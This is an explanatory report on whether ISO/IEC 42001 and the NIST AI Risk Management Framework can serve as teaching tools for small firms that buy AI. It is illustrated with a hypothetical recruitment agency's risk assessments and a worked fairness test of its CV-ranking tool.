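# AI management standards as teaching tools for organizations without safety expertise

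## What are AI management standards, and what could they teach?

AI management standards are documents that describe how an organization should govern the artificial intelligence it builds or uses, including who is responsible for it, how to judge its risks, what records to keep and when to review them. The two best known are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that organizations can be certified against, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary guidance without certification. Both apply to organizations of any size, including those that only buy AI from others.

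The documents could teach such buyers, and could also give customers and regulators evidence to rely on. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an introduction to the standard from the Estonian standards body, presents the standard as a way to manage risk better inside the organization and to gain more trust from the people who deal with it. These two claims need different evidence, since a standard could achieve one benefit without the other.

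### Small firms that buy AI

A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its own work. It has usually bought the system from a provider, the organization that developed it or put it on the market. A hypothetical example is a recruitment agency with twelve staff that pays for a chatbot to draft emails and a tool to rank job applicants. Nobody there has trained a model or is responsible for asking how one might fail. If the tool ranks a good applicant last for a bad reason, the agency is still the one that rejects the applicant.

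Estimates of how many small firms use AI vary a good deal. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that under 20% of American firms with four or fewer employees said they used AI, against 37% of firms with at least 250. Fed Small Business' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) gives a figure of 46% for firms with up to 499 employees, but it uses a convenience sample. The wording of survey questions also affects the estimates. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out drafting emails; it now asks about any business function.

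British figures differ even more. In *AI Adoption Research*, a survey that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned in early 2025, 14% of micro businesses used AI. In the department's *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, with interviews from October 2025 to January 2026, 41% did. Some of the difference must be growth. But the later survey measured AI use only among businesses that handle digitised data, and it counted free tools such as ChatGPT. Interviewers for the earlier survey spoke to whoever oversaw technology, so they would have missed staff who used a chatbot without telling anyone.

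The later survey also covered policies on AI, and there the gap between small and large is much wider than the gap in use.

| Business size | Use AI (of those handling digitised data) | Have a formal written AI policy (of those using AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Sole traders | 40% | 3% |
| Micro (up to 9 employees) | 41% | 8% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 51% | 17% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 58% | 22% |
| Large (250 or more) | 82% | 56% |

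Use roughly doubles from the top row to the bottom. Written policies become about nineteen times as common.

Expertise is also scarce. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Douglas and Radukic, 2026) surveyed 801 British employers in the spring of 2024 and found that 5% had staff able to develop AI models. People who can build a model don't necessarily know how it can go wrong in a recruitment office, so the share with a safety specialist is presumably lower. Only 11% had done any AI training in the previous year. Half were unsure which training was relevant to them, and 47% lacked the time. *Aligning Socio-Technical Systems* (Amanollahnejad, Fosso-Wamba and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of dedicated IT staff among the barriers that earlier research found in smaller firms.

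The pattern is similar outside Britain. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* surveyed a representative sample of over 5,000 small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in seven countries in late 2024. It found that 31% used generative AI, and a third or fewer of those users were training staff, setting internal guidelines or looking into the legal issues. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) classes 76% of the AI-using firms in a newer OECD survey as "novices", meaning they use simple off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks. That sample is not representative. The firms were customers of digital platforms and so already at ease with software, which suggests that AI use among SMEs in general is probably at least as basic. When the surveyed firms needed digital skills of any kind, 32% turned to internet search and 29% to outside consultants.

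In Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026), 73% of the small-business owners surveyed said they would benefit from more training and resources. All of them had taken part in the bank's own small-business programme, so they may be keener on training than most.

### What a management system standard is

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organization plans, runs, checks and improves an activity, but not for the results it must reach. According to Dansk Standard's *What is a management system*, a good system in a small firm means a clear set of operations and a clear role for each employee.

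These standards are built on a loop that standards bodies call plan-do-check-act. At the recruitment agency, planning would mean listing the AI tools in use, working out whom each one could harm, and setting a rule, such as requiring a person to read every application before a low ranking can lead to a rejection. Doing would mean giving somebody the job of enforcing the rule and showing colleagues how to follow it. To check, the manager might review fifty rejections at the end of the quarter and find that nobody had read the applications on busy days. Acting would mean changing something in response, perhaps adding a software setting that holds each rejection until someone opens the file. Then the loop starts again. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records that keeps this loop going for the AI an organization develops or uses.

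A product standard for bicycle helmets, by contrast, limits the force that reaches the head, and a laboratory can measure that force by dropping a helmet. A management system standard sets no limit on how many good applicants a ranking tool may wrongly reject, so the agency chooses its own limit and could choose badly.

A standard is also not a law. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, and it attaches duties to particular systems, according to their intended purpose, and to roles such as provider and deployer. It lists employment as a high-risk use, so an agency in the EU will have duties over its ranking tool whether or not the agency is certified. Those duties start on 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed this part of the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organization's processes, while law,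 contract or circumstance determines which risks are unacceptable.

The difference from a checklist, a fixed set of items to tick off, is less sharp. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain a list of controls, which are measures that reduce a risk, such as keeping a record of the AI systems in use. But the firm has to decide which controls suit its own risks, explain why, and check later whether they worked. That judgement is the hard part for a firm with no specialist, and a checklist would not require it.

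### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It was the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system, and it shares its structure with two older standards, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. That structure will be familiar to a firm that already uses one of those, but the twelve-person agency probably uses neither. EVS notes that the standard covers organizations that only manage AI systems from third parties. In the standard's terms, the agency would be an "AI customer". European standards bodies have since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard.

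NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, eleven months earlier. It guides organizations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. It has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and lists the qualities that make a system trustworthy. In July 2024 NIST added a companion on generative AI with more than two hundred suggested actions, and it is now revising the main text. No body certifies anyone against the framework, but Dhiman recounts that Colorado's first AI Act recognized both documents as a basis for a legal defence, until the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

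Certification is a written statement by an outside body that an organization's management system meets a standard. Accreditation is official recognition that the certification body is competent to do this. ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* explains that certification is possible only against a document that contains requirements. Guidance contains none, so it can't lead to a certificate. ISO also distinguishes between audits by the organization itself, by outsiders with an interest in it, such as customers, and by an independent body. Only an independent audit can lead to a certificate.

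A certificate may also cover less than a reader assumes. ISO's definition of a management system, as reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways, allows the scope to be the whole organization or only certain functions or sections. An agency that uses an email chatbot and a ranking tool could in principle certify how it manages the chatbot and leave out the ranking tool.

### What a curriculum would need

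"Curriculum" here means a document that teaches, so it must supply content, an order of study, exercises, feedback and a test. For the agency, the content would be what can go wrong with AI it buys, such as a chatbot that invents a salary figure or a ranking tool that marks applicants down for career breaks. Order matters because a beginner doesn't know what to do first, and half of the employers in the survey by Fenton and colleagues could not tell which training was relevant. An exercise would be a task using the agency's own material, such as writing out what happens to an applicant whom the tool ranks wrongly.

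A document on its own seems weakest at providing feedback. The agency can write a risk assessment, but nobody there can tell a good one from a thin one. Some evidence suggests that managers are poor judges of their staff's ability in this area. Fenton and colleagues report that 61% of employers with AI-using staff rated them good at keeping information safe when using AI, while in a separate survey only 19% of full-time workers felt confident that they could do it. The samples differ, so the size of the gap is not reliable, but its direction is still a reason not to let a firm assess its own work.

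The last part of teaching is a test that the learner can fail. An internal audit might serve if the auditor knows enough to recognize a failure. A certification audit could serve better, and it would then both test the firm and give its customers evidence. How much a firm learns also depends on how it uses consultants. A consultant who argues over the ranking tool with staff gives them feedback that the text cannot, but one who writes all the documents in two weeks does the exercises that staff would have learned from.

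### What would count as evidence

If a standard teaches, practice should improve after a firm adopts it, with or without a certificate, and the improvement should last after the consultant leaves and the audit ends. To test this, a researcher would have to observe conduct before and after adoption, such as how often recruiters actually read job applications, and compare it with conduct at similar firms that did not adopt a standard. The NIST framework is useful for this test because its users have no certification audit to prepare for. If only certified firms improve, the audit may have taught them, or they may have changed their conduct just for the auditor's visit. The researcher would have to check again some years later to tell which.

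Assurance means evidence that lets an outsider rely on a claim about an organization or a system. A certificate provides assurance if it helps customers tell better-run agencies from worse ones. Holders should then perform better than non-holders on things that matter to outsiders, such as complaints, errors and incidents, and audits should catch the firms that don't. Checking whether the firms that auditors turned away or stripped of their certificates were the ones with the problems would settle this. A high pass rate wouldn't, because it could mean either that only good firms apply or that auditors pass everyone.

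The two readings differ most clearly over the selection effect, which is a difference between certified and uncertified organizations that existed before certification, whereas the treatment effect is the change caused by adopting the standard. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* illustrates how easily a selection effect can be mistaken for a treatment effect. Among AI-using businesses that said they understood the regulatory guidance on AI, 30% had a formal written policy, compared with 1% of those unaware of any guidance. This gap could exist even if the guidance didn't teach firms to write policies. Large businesses were the most likely both to understand the guidance and to have a policy, and a company with a compliance department would probably do both even if reading the guidance had no effect.

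If certified firms differed from uncertified ones only because careful firms are more likely to seek certification, the standards would not be teaching firms to be careful. Certification could still be useful as assurance, because a customer choosing between two agencies wants to know which one is careful and has little reason to mind how it became so.

Firms may or may not learn from a standard, and its audits may or may not screen out careless firms, so four combinations are possible. Some firms might learn from the standard, and auditors might fail the rest. Firms might learn while auditors pass everybody, which would make the certificate worthless to customers even though the text is worth reading. Careful firms might certify easily while careless ones fail or give up, with nobody learning anything. Or a firm might have a policy or certificate while its daily work stays the same, which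 researchers call decoupling, and an auditor who reads the policy but never checks that work might pass it.

There is little evidence to decide between these for AI, partly because the AI standards are new. A certificate typically runs for three years, so a firm certified against ISO/IEC 42001 in early 2024 has yet to finish its first cycle. The older standards for quality, the environment, workplace safety and information security have long records. Findings from those fields need some care when applied to AI, because a provider can update a ranking tool overnight, and the agency that checked it in March may be using a different tool in April.

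## What does ISO/IEC 42001 ask a small firm to learn and do?

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, and four annexes follow. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text without changes. In that text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks guidance.

Suppose the recruitment agency now has thirty staff. It buys a tool that ranks CVs against a vacancy, and a chatbot that answers candidates' questions on its website. An operations manager with no background in AI looks after both. The documents below are hypothetical drafts by this manager, since the standard contains no completed examples.

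### Clauses 4 and 5: what the firm uses and who is responsible

Under clause 4, the agency must work out which circumstances affect its use of AI, such as discrimination law, client contracts and its recruiters' workload. It must consider what each AI system is for and what its own role is. It is still an AI customer for both tools, and the candidates are "AI subjects". It must identify the people and bodies with an interest in its AI, decide which of their requirements its management system will address, and write down that system's scope. It must also determine whether climate change is relevant, which it can probably answer in one sentence.

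Clauses 4 to 10 don't mention an inventory, but the agency can hardly determine its role towards systems that it hasn't listed. A first draft might look like this:

| | CV-ranking tool | Candidate chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Puts the CVs for a vacancy in order of fit | Answers questions about vacancies and applications |
| Supplier | Software vendor, yearly subscription | Different vendor, monthly subscription |
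| People affected | All applicants, client employers | Anyone who uses the website |
| Data that goes in | CVs, job descriptions | Candidates' messages, the agency's web pages |
| Who can overrule it | Any recruiter | Nobody while a chat is under way |
| Not yet known | What the vendor trained it on, when it changes | Whether it invents answers on pay or visas |

The row of unknowns is probably the most useful, because it gives the manager a list of questions for the vendors. If the manager asks around the office, they might also find a third system, such as a free chatbot that a recruiter uses to summarize CVs.

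Clause 5, on leadership, requires the agency's directors to provide resources, adopt an AI policy, and give someone the responsibility and authority to keep the management system in line with the standard and report on its performance. In a firm of thirty, both tasks probably go to the operations manager. The policy must suit the agency's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and commit the agency to meeting applicable requirements and continuing to improve.

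A director could write such a policy in an afternoon without mentioning rejected applicants. Annex B, the guidance on controls, is more helpful because it recommends that the policy include a process for handling exceptions. To write that process, the agency must decide what to do when a recruiter with two hundred CVs and a deadline wants to skip the reading.

### Clause 6: impacts, risks and controls

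The agency does most of its thinking under clause 6. It sets objectives for its use of AI, which should be measurable if practicable, and criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then assesses its risks, chooses how to treat them, and assesses how its AI systems affect people.

It makes sense for the agency to do the impact assessment first, even though it comes last of these in the text, because the agency has to consider its results when assessing risks. According to the standard's introduction, firms don't have to implement the requirements in the order they appear. A beginner who worked through the clauses in order would assess risks before learning that the impact assessment should inform that work.

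#### Impact assessment

An AI system impact assessment covers a system's potential consequences for individuals, groups and societies. The agency must consider the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse in the setting where it runs. Dhiman describes the assessment as being for systems with high potential impact, but the clauses don't limit it to those. On a plain reading, the chatbot needs an assessment too, though Annex B lets the agency define the circumstances that call for one.

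A companion standard helps with this step. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), usually called ISO/IEC 42005, is guidance only. It includes a classification of harms and benefits, a seven-page example template, and an annex on using it together with ISO/IEC 42001. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, from January 2025, describes a way to save effort: a firm can use a brief version of the assessment to decide which systems need the full one. The agency might give the chatbot half a page and concentrate on the ranking tool. Using some of the headings in ISO/IEC 42005, its draft could read:

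| Heading | CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Put CVs in order, so that recruiters read the likeliest matches first |
| Foreseeable misuse | On busy days recruiters stop reading halfway down the list |
| People directly affected | All applicants, especially those with unusual CVs, such as people returning from a career break |
| Benefits | Faster replies, and more time for recruiters to talk to candidates |
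| Harms | A qualified person loses an interview and never learns why. The agency uses the tool for every client, so the same person may lose many interviews |
| Failure | A vendor's update changes the rankings and nobody notices |
| Measures | A recruiter opens every CV before rejecting it. Candidates can ask for a second look |
| Repeat when | The vendor updates the tool, the law changes, or the agency starts recruiting for a new sector |

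The entry on harms takes some insight to complete. A manager who thinks about one vacancy at a time could easily miss that a single tool repeats its mistakes across all of them. The clause also covers effects on society, where the problem is larger. If most agencies in a city buy the same product, a person it ranks badly may struggle to find work anywhere there. Annex B lists access to employment opportunities among the possible societal impacts, but the manager has to work out alone how widespread use of one product could limit that access.

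The template in the final draft also has sections on data, algorithms and models, which the agency cannot fill in without asking the vendor. Annex B recommends that a firm obtain adequate documentation from its supplier and require corrective action if a system doesn't perform as intended. A vendor with thousands of customers may not do much for one with thirty staff. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, goes further and recommends contracts with audit rights, duties to report incidents and terms for leaving. An agency this small will probably get some of these terms only if the vendor already offers them to everyone.

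#### Risk assessment

Clause 6.1.2 requires the firm to have a process for identifying risks to its AI objectives, estimating their likelihood and consequences, and comparing the risks with its criteria. The firm must assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself.

A poor entry in the agency's risk register might list "bias", with medium likelihood, medium impact and "human oversight" as the treatment. A better one would describe how the harm happens. The tool ranks qualified people with career breaks near the bottom, and hurried recruiters reject them without reading their CVs. The applicant loses an interview, the client loses a good candidate, and the agency may face a discrimination complaint. The likelihood is unknown, so the agency treats it as high until it has checked some past rankings. The agency's risk criteria rule out rejecting anyone on a ranking alone,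 so the risk is currently unacceptable. As treatment, the agency changes a setting so that nobody can send a rejection before opening the CV. Some risk remains, because a recruiter may open the CV and still defer to the ranking. The managing director accepts the remaining risk for three months.

Both entries have roughly the parts the clause calls for, and the clause contains no example to show the manager which is better. It does require a process that, when repeated, can give "consistent, valid and comparable results". An expert could reject the poor entry as not "valid", since nobody can say what "medium" is based on, but the manager who wrote it probably wouldn't see the problem.

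As prompts, Annex C lists eleven possible objectives, including fairness, privacy and safety, and seven sources of risk, including lack of transparency, level of automation and technology readiness. Each gets only a sentence or two. For example, the entry on automation states that its level can affect safety, fairness or security, but doesn't explain how. Readers who already know that people tend to defer to a computer's ranking will recognize the problem, but others may not. The entry on technology readiness comes closer to describing it, since it mentions complacency about mature technology.

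ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 23894, covers the same subjects at greater length. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023), the Australian edition, has annexes whose headings match the objectives and risk sources in Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001. Some of its advice would help the agency directly, such as asking people affected by automated decisions what they would consider unfair. Two or three former applicants might bring up career breaks, which the agency's staff may not have considered.

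ISO/IEC 23894 extends ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, so a reader needs both. ISO/IEC 23894 has a table that applies the principles of ISO 31000 to AI, but the first three rows contain only the remark "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". It also includes a warning that standards define risk differently and that this often causes confusion. In ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 42001 a risk can be good or bad, whereas some safety standards use the word only for possible harm.

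#### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Once the agency has chosen its treatments, it must work out which controls those treatments need and compare them with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any necessary ones. Annex A has 38 controls in nine groups. Three are about policies, two about internal organization, five about resources, four about assessing impacts, nine about the life cycle of an AI system, five about data, four about information for interested parties, three about the use of AI, and three about suppliers and customers. The groups have ten control objectives, not nine as Dhiman counts, because the life-cycle group has two.

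A firm doesn't have to adopt all 38, and it can add its own. It does have to produce a statement of applicability, the record of which controls it adopts or leaves out, with reasons. Three lines of the agency's statement might be:

| Control | Decision | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A.9.4 Intended use of the AI system | Included | Recruiters could treat a ranking as a decision. The agency checks every quarter that they open CVs before rejecting them |
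| A.10.3 Suppliers | Included | The vendor can change the ranking tool at any time. The agency will ask for notice of updates and a summary of the vendor's tests |
| A.6.2.3 Documentation of AI system design and development | Excluded | The agency designs and develops neither system. Its risk assessment identified no risk that this control would reduce, and no law or contract requires it. The agency will reconsider if it has a tool trained on its own CVs |

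The reasons for the exclusion follow clause 6.1.3, which allows a firm to leave out a control if its risk assessment doesn't show that the control is necessary and no outside rule requires it. An entry that said only "Not applicable, we buy our AI" would give nobody a reason to review the exclusion if the agency's use of the tool changed.

It would also tempt the manager to cut too much. A firm that builds no AI might drop the life-cycle and data groups because of their titles, and lose controls that apply to using AI. The life-cycle group includes controls on monitoring a system in operation (A.6.2.6) and on keeping event logs while it is in use (A.6.2.8). The data group includes one on the quality of data used to "develop and operate" a system (A.7.4), and the CVs that the agency uploads are such data. If the software that reads them garbles a two-column layout, the tool may rank a good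 applicant last.

A mistake in the risk assessment can carry through to this stage. The assessment determines which controls are necessary, so if the manager never thought of a risk, the firm can justify excluding the control that would have dealt with it. The comparison with Annex A gives some protection, because its 38 controls can remind a firm of what it missed. The comparison works best for a reader who can imagine what each control would prevent.

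### Clause 7: competence and awareness

Clause 7.2 comes closest to requiring teaching. The agency must determine what competence people need if their work affects how its AI performs, and make sure they have it through education, training or experience. If they lack it, the agency must act, evaluate whether the action worked, and keep evidence. A note lists training, mentoring, moving staff between jobs, and hiring or contracting competent people as possible actions.

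This is reasonable but somewhat circular, because a firm needs some competence to know what competence it lacks. The operations manager might decide that recruiters need to know how to use the ranking tool, and book the vendor's one-hour introduction. Recruiters probably also need to know when to distrust the tool, and the vendor has little reason to dwell on that.

Annex B's guidance doesn't resolve the difficulty. Its examples of the people a firm may need include data scientists, AI researchers, and experts on safety, security and privacy. Annex C lists AI expertise as a possible objective because "dedicated specialists with interdisciplinary skill sets" are needed. The agency has no such specialist and will probably never hire one. It could pay for a few days of a specialist's time, which the note on contracting allows.

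The duty to evaluate training is more promising. The manager could mix ten CVs that the tool ranked badly with ten that it ranked well, and see whether recruiters can tell which are which after the training. If they can't, the course failed. But clause 7.2 doesn't require a test like this, and an attendance list with a satisfaction survey is much easier to produce.

Under clause 7.3, on awareness, people who work for the agency must be aware of the AI policy, how they contribute to the management system, and what follows if they don't conform to its requirements. The clause doesn't require them to know how the ranking tool can go wrong, so a recruiter who has never seen a bad ranking could meet it and still be a poor check on the tool. Annex B partly makes up for this by recommending that people who oversee an AI system be trained in its instructions and in their own duties. It also recommends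 that reviewers have the authority to override the system.

### Clauses 8 to 10: running, checking and correcting

Clause 8 requires the agency to carry out what it planned. It must repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are due. It must also control outside products that matter to its management system. This is awkward for bought AI because the vendor makes most of the changes. The agency can reassess its ranking tool after an update only if it knows about the update, so a contract clause requiring notice or regular checks of the vendor's release notes will help more than scheduled reassessments.

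Clause 9 requires the agency to decide what to measure, how and when. The agency must also conduct internal audits at planned intervals to establish whether the management system meets the agency's own requirements and those of the standard, and whether the agency has put the system into practice. Its directors review the whole system.

The agency must choose auditors who are objective and impartial. The operations manager is a poor choice, having written most of the documents, but may be the only person in a firm of thirty who understands them. The office manager could check whether recruiters opened the CVs they rejected, but might not be able to judge whether the risk assessment was any good. The standard's definition of an internal audit allows an outsider to conduct it for the firm, which may be the better choice if the outsider knows something about AI in recruitment and explains the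 findings to staff.

Clause 10 covers what a firm does when something goes wrong, and a firm without a specialist may learn more from it than from any other clause. Suppose the audit finds that nobody had opened 11 of 50 rejected CVs. The agency first has to correct the problem and deal with the consequences, so a recruiter reads the 11 CVs and calls back anyone who deserved an interview. The agency then looks for the cause. Perhaps all 11 date from Mondays, when the weekend's applications arrive and only one recruiter is on duty. It also checks whether the same thing could happen in other situations, such as during holidays. After it adds a second recruiter on Mondays, it has to check whether the change worked.

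The agency knows how its Mondays go better than any AI specialist would. It can also check on its own whether the new rota helped, by counting the unopened CVs next quarter.

However, corrective action starts from a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. If recruiters open every CV but still follow the ranking, they have kept the agency's rule and an auditor may find nothing to correct, even though the same applicants miss out on interviews. The agency would notice only if it had set an objective for the result, such as a maximum share of low-ranked applicants whom a second reader would have invited. Clause 8.1 requires the agency to monitor whether its controls are effective and to consider corrective action if they don't achieve the intended results, but the agency has to state those results first. A manager who doesn't know that people defer to rankings may never think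 to measure the effect.

### The standard as a curriculum

ISO/IEC 42001 is strongest on exercises, one of the five parts of a curriculum. The inventory, the impact assessment, the risk entry and the statement of applicability make the agency apply general ideas to its own tools, and a manager who does them honestly would learn a good deal. The standard supplies some content, mostly as headings, but no order of study. Corrective action is its main source of feedback. The internal audit serves as a test, which the firm sets and marks itself.

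The standard's main weakness is that it requires a firm to be competent and to assess its risks validly, but gives it very little help in recognizing a good answer. Annex B lists eight areas in which an AI system might affect people, from fairness to human rights, but gives no example of a sound judgement in any of them. Its more detailed guidance is often too technical for a small firm without safety expertise. In one of its few worked illustrations, a firm chooses the F1 score as its measure of performance. That score combines the share of a tool's picks that are right with the share of the right candidates that it picks. Annex B does not explain this and refers the reader to another standard.

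A defender of the standard could reply that it has to fit a hospital and a bank as well as a recruitment agency, and that a model answer for one would mislead the others. The introduction says that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and that firms can draw on other frameworks, other standards and their own experience. Annex B also runs to about 25 pages, compared with 12 for the requirements, and the companion standards add more.

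This is a good reason not to prescribe answers, but a weaker reason to leave out examples. Three completed risk entries from different industries, each next to a poor version, would show a beginner what "valid" means in practice without binding anyone. The template in ISO/IEC 42005 helps the agency by listing the questions to answer, but the agency still has to judge its answers itself.

Some evidence suggests that the gap extends beyond this standard. In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) analysed more than 40 regulatory documents, including ISO/IEC 42005 and the NIST framework. They found detailed requirements for how to structure a risk assessment but too little practical guidance on carrying one out. Many of these documents are laws, so the finding applies to AI governance in general and only indirectly to ISO/IEC 42001.

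Free guides can fill part of the gap, but a beginner cannot easily check them. The Cloud Security Alliance's summary for firms that use bought AI suits the agency quite well. It lists the main concerns as over-reliance on outputs, discriminatory results in areas such as hiring, and opaque suppliers, and is more specific than anything in Annex C. But it numbers human oversight as A.8.4, which is the control on communicating incidents in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, and it puts supplier management under A.9 instead of A.10. A specialist would notice these errors at once, but the operations manager might copy the wrong numbers into the statement of applicability.

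### Time and cost

There is little evidence from small certified firms about what they changed, what they paid or how long it took. Among the guides, one reseller offers ISO/IEC 42005 for about $229, and another listed ISO/IEC 23894 at about €156 in 2024. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 42001 itself cost extra. These are small sums for a firm of thirty, and staff time probably costs far more. By a simple count, clauses 4 to 10 call for about twenty kinds of document or record, although the agency could keep several of them in one spreadsheet. According to a note in clause 7.5, the amount of documentation can vary with the size of the organization.

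SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* estimates that a firm that already runs an information-security system under ISO/IEC 27001 can be ready for certification in 90 days, and that firms starting from scratch usually need four to six months. This is a vendor's estimate, not a certified firm's account, and it could be optimistic for a manager who has another job. If it is roughly right, experience with ISO/IEC 27001 saves between a quarter and half of the time, which suggests that a good part of the work is general routines, such as document control and internal audit, that have little to do with AI.

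Four to six months also leaves little time for the learning that clause 10 makes possible. An agency that checks its rejections every quarter would have only one or two rounds of results by the time it was ready for its certification audit, and might not yet know whether the second recruiter on Mondays had made a difference.

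## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework teach, and what does it assume readers know?

The NIST framework is free and comes with much more explanation than ISO/IEC 42001, so a small firm could start using it without a budget. More than 240 organizations contributed to it over 18 months, according to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is only guidance, so the agency's operations manager may ignore any part of it, but it is difficult to know which parts to ignore.

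### Functions, categories and suggested actions

The first half of the framework explains how to think about AI risk and describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including safety, explainability, and fairness with harmful bias managed. The second half, called the Core, has four functions. These are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, according to an unsigned online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*.

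| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What the agency might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Decide who may buy an AI tool and who can switch it off |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Write down what the ranking tool is for and which applicants it could harm |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Compare how often the tool shortlists different groups |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Pause the tool until the vendor explains a gap |

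Govern applies to everything an organization does with AI, while the other functions can apply to one system at a time. Each subcategory describes, in a sentence or two, something the organization should have in place. For example, one under Govern covers having a way to inventory AI systems, which ISO/IEC 42001 only implies.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a sequence. Map, Measure, Manage is still a sensible order for a beginner, since a firm can't test for a harm it hasn't thought of.

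The Playbook, a companion website, gives each subcategory a short explanation, a list of suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and a reading list. NIST's *Playbook FAQ* describes the suggestions as "specific but not too granular", because NIST wants to avoid prescribing what firms do. NIST also invites organizations to use as many or as few of them as they like. An experienced risk manager would welcome that freedom, but the operations manager, who has perhaps one free afternoon a week, would probably prefer to be told which ten suggestions to start with.

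### One subcategory in detail

MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias, is probably the subcategory that matters most for the ranking tool. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on that function, says that fairness and bias, as identified under the Map function, "are evaluated and results are documented". That sentence doesn't specify who evaluates them, by what method, or how large a difference is too large.

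The NIST AI Risk Management Framework explains bias well. It divides bias into systemic bias, which comes from institutions and society; computational and statistical bias, which often comes from unrepresentative data; and human-cognitive bias, which comes from how people interpret a system's output. A recruiter who trusts a ranking because a computer produced it shows human-cognitive bias. The framework also notes that a system with balanced results across demographic groups may still shut out people with disabilities, which a beginner could easily miss.

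The Playbook then lists 24 suggested actions. The most detailed one describes a fairness assessment. The firm identifies the kinds of harm, such as the loss of an opportunity, and the groups that could suffer them, including overlapping groups such as older women. It then quantifies each harm and looks for differences between the groups. Other actions concern what the firm does with the result. The agency could do only some of this itself.

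| Suggested action | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Ask affected people which harms to look for | The agency, by talking to a few former applicants |
| Compare results across groups | The agency, if it knows which group each applicant belongs to |
| Define an acceptable level of difference | The agency, probably with a lawyer's help |
| Find inputs that stand in for group membership, such as a postcode | Mostly the vendor |
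| Adjust the data or the model to reduce bias | Only the vendor |

The documentation questions vary in difficulty. One is whether the system unfairly advantages or disadvantages a social group, in what ways, and what the organization did about it. A manager could usefully spend a morning on that question. Another is whether the organization used adversarial machine-learning methods to measure bias, which hardly anyone in a firm of thirty could answer. The reading list has about thirty entries, most of them academic.

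### The agency tests its shortlisting tool

Suppose the manager tries the comparison and finds that 200 men and 200 women applied through the agency last quarter, and that the tool shortlisted 60 of the men and 44 of the women. The rates are 30% for men and 22% for women, a gap of eight percentage points, and the women's rate is 0.73 times the men's.

NIST includes "statistical hypothesis tests" among the possible measures, so the manager looks up how to do one. If the tool had the same underlying rate for both sexes, the best estimate of that rate would be 104 out of 400, or 26%. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is then:

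√(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.044

Dividing the gap of 0.08 by this gives z ≈ 1.8, or a p-value of about 0.07. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 7 times in 100.

It isn't clear what the agency should conclude. Researchers usually treat a p-value above 0.05 as "not significant", so by that convention the agency has found no significant difference. But its ratio of 0.73 falls below the four-fifths threshold that US government agencies adopted in 1978. Under that rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. Neither threshold appears under MEASURE 2.11. NIST recommends that firms define "acceptable levels of difference" in line with their own policies, the law and ethical standards.

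NIST had reason to leave the threshold open. Its *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) acknowledges that US regulators and courts have no uniform approach to measuring impermissible bias. Any single number would have been wrong for somebody. However, NIST could have described the common conventions and explained how they can give conflicting results.

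The manager will probably misread "not significant" as "no bias" and file the result. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about half a point in women's favour to 17 points in men's, so the data fit both a fair tool and a very unfair one. A few people could also change the conclusion. With two fewer women on the shortlist, the p-value would be about 0.04, and with four more, the ratio would reach 0.80.

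The sample is too small. If the true rates were 30% and 22%, a test on 200 applicants of each sex would miss the gap more than half the time. The agency would need about 470 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the same rates held among 400 men and 400 women, the p-value would fall to about 0.01. The sensible course is to treat the question as unresolved, add next quarter's applicants, and have recruiters read the low-ranked CVs in the meantime.

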